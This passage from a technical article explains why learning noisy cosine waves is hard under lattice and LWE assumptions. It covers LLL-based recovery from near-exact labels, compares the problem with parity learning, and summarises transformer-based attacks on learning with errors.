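where each error is at most β in size. Song and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this target if β shrinks only polynomially with d, the frequency ‖w*‖ is at least 2√d, and a standard assumption in cryptography holds. Even weak learning is then impossible, meaning that no such algorithm can beat the best constant prediction by a margin that shrinks only polynomially.

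The assumption is about lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and the shortest vector problem is to find its shortest nonzero vector. Cryptographers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can always find a nonzero vector whose length is within a polynomial factor of the shortest.

The link between waves and lattices is a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Its examples are vectors a of whole numbers modulo q, and the label of a is a·s plus a small random error, modulo q, for a secret vector s. LPN is similar, with q = 2. In the continuous version, x is Gaussian and the label is

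z = w*·x + ξ mod 1,

where ξ is small Gaussian noise. The task is to distinguish these labels from random numbers that have nothing to do with x. Bruna, Regev and colleagues had proved that an efficient algorithm for this task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the approximate shortest vector problem.

Song and colleagues turn this into a result about learning by replacing each label z with cos(2πz). Adding whole periods doesn't change a cosine, so cos(2πz) equals cos(2π w*·x) up to an error of at most 2π|ξ|. An algorithm that learns noisy cosine waves can therefore train on the transformed examples. If its predictor beats a constant on new examples, the labels came from a hidden direction, because no predictor could do so on random labels. The learning algorithm would therefore solve the continuous problem, and so the lattice problem too.

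The same argument works for any periodic function without jumps or arbitrarily steep slopes, such as a triangle wave. The argument also doesn't need an adversary to choose the errors, because the errors ξ produces are random.

### Why the frequency has to be high

The condition ‖w*‖ ≥ 2√d comes from the theorem of Bruna, Regev and colleagues. The threshold 2√d is about 12.6 times the frequency at which Shamir's variance bound starts to be useful for Gaussian inputs.

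Some lower limit is necessary, because a slow wave reveals its direction in simple averages. Let u be a unit vector, and average h(x)·((u·x)² − 1) over the inputs. The result is zero if u is perpendicular to w*. If u points along w*, its size is

4π²‖w*‖²·exp(−2π²‖w*‖²).

A learner can find this direction by estimating the average of h(x) times each product of two input coordinates. At frequency ½, the signal is 0.07, which a moderate sample can detect. It falls to 10^−7 at frequency 1 and to about 10^−3425 at frequency 20, which is 2√d for d = 100 input coordinates.

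Ordinary networks are also hard to learn, since a ReLU network with one hidden layer of polynomial width can closely approximate the wave. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* describes an efficient algorithm for one-hidden-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, but it doesn't apply here. It requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be clearly independent of one another, and in a network for a wave they all point along w*.

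### Recovering a wave from nearly exact labels

If the labels are accurate enough, an algebraic method can recover w* from only d + 1 examples. Song and colleagues first apply the inverse cosine to each label, which gives the distance z_i from w*·x_i to the nearest whole number. Therefore

w*·x_i = ε_i z_i + K_i,

where the sign ε_i and the whole number K_i are unknown. If they were known, these would be ordinary linear equations for w*.

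To find them, the algorithm uses the fact that d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are always linearly dependent. It computes numbers λ_i, not all zero, for which Σ_i λ_i x_i = 0. Multiplying each equation by λ_i and adding them up eliminates w*:

Σ_i ε_i (λ_i z_i) + Σ_i K_i λ_i = 0.

The algorithm has the 2d + 2 numbers λ_i z_i and λ_i and must find the integer coefficients that make their weighted sum zero. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm can find them. It takes a lattice and returns a fairly short vector, which may be exponentially longer than the shortest one. Song and colleagues construct a lattice in which a vector is short only if its coefficients are moderate in size and the weighted sum is almost exactly zero. If the numbers have enough digits, LLL can return only multiples of the true coefficients.

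The number of digits grows like d³, and the proof allows label errors of at most exp(−(d log d)³). For 10 inputs, the labels would have to be accurate to about 5,300 decimal places. 64-bit arithmetic stores about 16 digits, so its rounding errors alone are far larger than the theorem allows. LLL is also slow on such long numbers. Its running time grows like d⁶ times the cube of the number of digits, or roughly d^15.

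The problem's difficulty is unknown when the errors are between polynomially and exponentially small. Song and colleagues conjecture that it is still hard with errors of size exp(−d^c), where c is between 0 and 1. They also show that the labels contain enough information to find w* even when the errors are as large as a small constant. Their method lists enough directions that at least one is close to any possible w*, then picks the direction consistent with the most labels. With 30 inputs and a frequency of 2√30, or about 11, the list would need more than 10^60 directions.

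### The assumptions in late 2026

LPN and the lattice problem may turn out to be easier than cryptographers believe, though researchers were still relying on LPN in August 2026. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, use LPN to study a generator that produces random bits one at a time, each with a probability that depends on the previous d bits. A learner that sees the whole sequence can learn such generators in polynomial time, but if LPN is hard, a learner that sees only the final bit cannot. This result extends the benefit of labelled intermediate steps to random sequences, and its lower bound covers every efficient algorithm.

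Lattice problems have seen more change. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices in quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial. Module lattices have extra algebraic structure, and several encryption and signature standards use them. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's statement *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack exploits that structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems that use either kind of lattice. The hardness result for cosine waves relies on lattices in general, so it is unaffected.

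*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for LWE without extra structure that takes time 2^(Θ(d/ln ln d)) for some ranges of the modulus and the error. The improvement over exponential time is small, since ln ln d is only about 2.6 when d is a million.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a logical formula has a solution takes exponential time in the worst case. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, uses that result to derive a subexponential attack on some structured forms of LWE, including one with secrets of zeros and ones. Smart's attack is not practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.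 The hardness results for learning rule out polynomial-time algorithms, and none of these classical attacks runs in polynomial time.

### The two classes side by side

The table shows how the required resources grow with d. The waves have frequency 2√d. "Gradient descent" here means descent with approximate population gradients.

| Method | Parity, correct labels | Parity, constant share of labels wrong | Cosine, exponentially small errors | Cosine, polynomially small errors |
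|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| Statistical queries | Exponential | Exponential | More than polynomial | More than polynomial |
| Algebraic or lattice methods | About d³ (elimination) | 2^(O(d/log d)) (Blum and colleagues) | Polynomial (LLL) | Not polynomial, if the lattice assumption holds |
| Exhaustive search | 2^d | 2^d | exp(O(d log d)) | exp(O(d log d)) |

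Other algorithms solve the same problem in polynomial time when the labels are exact, so the difficulty in that case is specific to gradient-based learning. With noisy labels, the problem itself is probably hard. Flipping a fraction ν of the labels makes little difference to gradient descent, since it only multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ν, but algebraic methods fail because they need exact equations. Even with noise, the algorithm of Blum and colleagues does better than gradient descent on parities.

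Parity labels are +1 or −1, so a learner can round away any error smaller than 1. Cosine labels can take any value between −1 and 1, so rounding can't remove small errors, which corrupt the equations.

Stochastic gradient descent can learn parities with a specially designed network when the labels are noiseless. Training a polynomial-size network for polynomially many steps is a polynomial-time algorithm, so if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, no network design or batch size can make such training work when a constant share of the labels is wrong.

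### Networks that attack learning with errors

Since 2022, researchers have trained transformers to break LWE, with some success when the secret is sparse. The transformer learns to predict the label a·s mod q from a. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) points out that a network that learns to do this, even poorly, has implicitly learned the secret. If the secret consists of zeros and ones, the attacker adds q/2 to one entry of a and checks whether the prediction shifts by about q/2. If it does, that entry of the secret is 1.

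The first such attack, SALSA, handled up to 128 inputs, but only secrets with three nonzero entries, which exhaustive search could also find. Later versions first process the data with BKZ, a stronger relative of LLL. BKZ combines examples so that most coordinates of a become small compared with q, but this also makes the errors in the labels larger. The remaining coordinates, which stay as large as before, are the hard part for the network.

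*Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena et al., 2026) reports the following results for binary secrets (zeros and ones) and ternary secrets (which also allow −1).

| Inputs (d) | Modulus q | Coordinates left large | Most nonzero entries, binary | Most nonzero entries, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 2^12 | 143 | 14 | 12 |
| 256 | about 2^20 | 34 | 70 | 55 |
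| 512 | about 2^28 | 224 | 12 | 10 |
| 512 | about 2^41 | 46 | 75 | 75 |

These are the best cases. For 256 inputs and the larger modulus, the attack finds an estimated 38 per cent of binary secrets with 70 nonzero entries. Preprocessing for all four settings took around 42 million CPU hours, and some of the largest training sets were synthetic.

The network itself solves a much smaller problem than recovering the whole secret. It ranks the coordinates that BKZ left large by how likely the secret's entries there are to be nonzero, and a form of linear regression then finds the rest of the secret. The attack succeeded on secrets with at most eight nonzero entries among the large coordinates. There are about 18 million ways to choose 8 of 34 positions, which is comparable to the number of possibilities for the larger sparse parities that networks have learned.

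With 64 inputs and no preprocessing, Alfarano and colleagues recovered secrets with up to six nonzero entries using gradient-based training alone. For secrets with five nonzero entries, training failed with 50 million examples shown twice each but succeeded with 4 million shown ten times each, as long as the labels had no errors. Recovering secrets with six nonzero entries from noisy labels required 50 million examples shown 20 times each.
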